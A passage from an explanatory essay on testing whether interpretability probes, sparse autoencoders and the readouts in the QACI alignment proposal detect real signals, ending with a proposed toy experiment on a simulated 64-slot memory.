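Finally, people can *remove one group of readouts at a time*. A group might contain all the programs that read the same location or use the same piece of code. In the earlier example, readouts that tracked a fly made action B win with 11% of the weight, against 10% for the informative readouts that preferred A. Removing the fly-tracking group makes A win. The test shows which readouts the result depends on, but not whether they are right, because a correct result may also depend on a single group. The test can also miss a problem if two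 groups with 11% each prefer B, because removing either one still leaves B ahead.

Agreement and margins alone aren't enough to distinguish a signal from a shared error, so people need to change the signal and see whether the winner changes with it.

### Controls on real probes

Researchers who study neural networks already use some of these controls. When a probe predicts a property from a network's activations, the activations may contain that information, or the probe may just be flexible enough to learn almost anything. In 2019 John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed control tasks to tell these apart. For example, instead of training a probe to recognise parts of speech, researchers give every word a random label and train the probe to predict that. The labels have no linguistic meaning, so the probe can only memorise them. Hewitt and Liang define a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on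 the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. They found that popular kinds of probe had high accuracy but low selectivity. They also found that one layer of a language model gave slightly better accuracy on parts of speech, while another gave much better selectivity, so researchers who compared only accuracy could choose the wrong layer.

A control task detects memorisation, but not a probe that has learned the wrong property. Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025), in *Probing the Probes*, tested for this with 148 kinds of object in photographs. For horses, for instance, they trained a probe on 50 images with horses and 50 without. They then collected images without horses that the probe had wrongly classified as containing them, and trained a second probe to recognise those images. Finally, they tested whether the second probe, which had been trained without any images of horses,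 could identify new images that contained them.

Across all objects, these deliberately misdirected probes were right 74% of the time, compared with 81% for ordinary probes and 50% for guessing. The two kinds of probe also relied on similar patterns of activation, with an average similarity of 0.62 on a scale where identical patterns score 1. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues conclude that much of an ordinary probe's accuracy comes from features that tend to accompany the object, such as its surroundings.

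The experiment probably overstates this. The original probe was trained on real horses and selected the misleading images, so the selection could have passed some of what it learned about them to the new probe. Still, the new probe reached 74% accuracy without a single true example, so high accuracy doesn't establish what a probe has found. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) prove in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* that a probe may use unrelated features even when the right ones alone would give 100% accuracy, if the unrelated features also separate the examples that are hardest to classify.

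Sparse autoencoders need a different null control. They break a network's activations into many features that people try to interpret. In 2025 Thomas Heap and colleagues applied them to untrained language models with random weights. The resulting features scored about as well on an automated test of interpretability as features from trained models. A random network still preserves some patterns in the text it receives, so a feature can be meaningful without showing what a model has learned.

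### A toy experiment for QACI

Nobody can run QACI's readouts, but people could test the same idea on a simulated computer small enough to examine completely. Nobody seems to have run this kind of experiment, and the design below is a proposal.

The simulated memory has 64 slots of 64 bits each. One slot holds a random file, which stands in for QACI's question file. Another holds a 20-bit answer that identifies the right action. The remaining slots contain random data, counters, partial copies of other slots and the output of small programs, so a decoder that reads the wrong slot often finds structured data.

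The experimenters then run every decoder of up to 24 bits in a simple programming language, about 34 million programs, with a fixed limit on running time. Each decoder must return the random file and an answer, and it passes if the file is exactly right. A program this short can't contain a random 64-bit file, so it has to read the file from memory. But it can read the answer from the wrong slot, or scramble it, and still pass. The experimenters give shorter passing decoders more weight, as under a simplicity prior.

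There are two ways to turn an answer into scores. The first gives the named action a score of 1 and every other action a random-looking score between 0 and 1 that changes completely from answer to answer. Errors should then be nearly independent unless decoders return the same string. The second scores each action by the share of its bits that match the answer. This allows more shared error, because short programs may often return strings of zeros, which would favor actions with many zeros.

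The experimenters repeat the search on a thousand memories, each with a new file, a new answer and new data in the other slots, and measure:

- the total weight of the decoders that return the right answer every time, and of those that return it with every bit reversed
- the effective number of readouts, after merging decoders that always return the same strings
- the average score that the meaningless decoders give to each action across all the memories, which reveals any shared preference
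- how often the right action wins as the number of actions grows from 16 to about a million, which they can vary by using between 4 and 20 bits of the answer

Researchers can compare the success rate with the threshold formula. Whether a given rate is high enough depends on the effective number of readouts. If correct decoders have 4% of the weight, for example, 400 effective readouts allow a reliable choice among only two or three actions, while 40,000 allow a reliable choice among all strings of about 138 bits.

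The experimenters should also repeat every test in several programming languages and with different weights, raising the maximum decoder length one bit at a time. A single good result could come from a language in which the right decoder happens to be short.

A harder version would include QACI's counterfactual step. A small program in the simulated computer would stand in for the person, reading a question from the file and writing an answer by a known rule. The experimenters would then search for pairs of programs, one to find the file and the other to rebuild the memory with a new question in it. If each program can be up to 12 bits long, there are about 67 million pairs. Because the experimenters know how the simulated person should answer each new question, they could measure how much weight goes to pairs that find the original file correctly but scramble new questions.

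The clearest evidence against the noise cancelling would be if the same action kept winning when the answer changed. It would also be a bad sign if correct decoders had less weight than the threshold requires even for a few dozen actions, or if they fell further below it as longer decoders were added. Reversed decoders with as much weight as the correct ones would be another bad sign, because they would cancel out the correct ones. It would be some evidence that the noise cancels if correct decoders stayed above the threshold in every language, by a margin that grew with decoder length.

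The exact figures would not transfer to a real world-state. A physical description of a laptop is far more complex than 64 labelled slots, and a correct decoder for it would be much longer than 24 bits. The toy also has no rival universes, no chance copies of the file in distant places and no superintelligences that plant false answers, so success in it would be little evidence about QACI's defences against hostile readouts. Failure would not be conclusive either, because QACI's observation files contain far more detail than a 64-bit string and might exclude more of the wrong locations. The experimenters would also compute the average exactly, while QACI's AI would have to guess it and could ignore noise that it can't predict.

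A failure caused by slightly altered copies of correct decoders would be more likely to carry over from a small memory to a large one. A program that reads new questions backwards takes only a few extra bits in a small memory, and there is no obvious reason it would take more in a large one.
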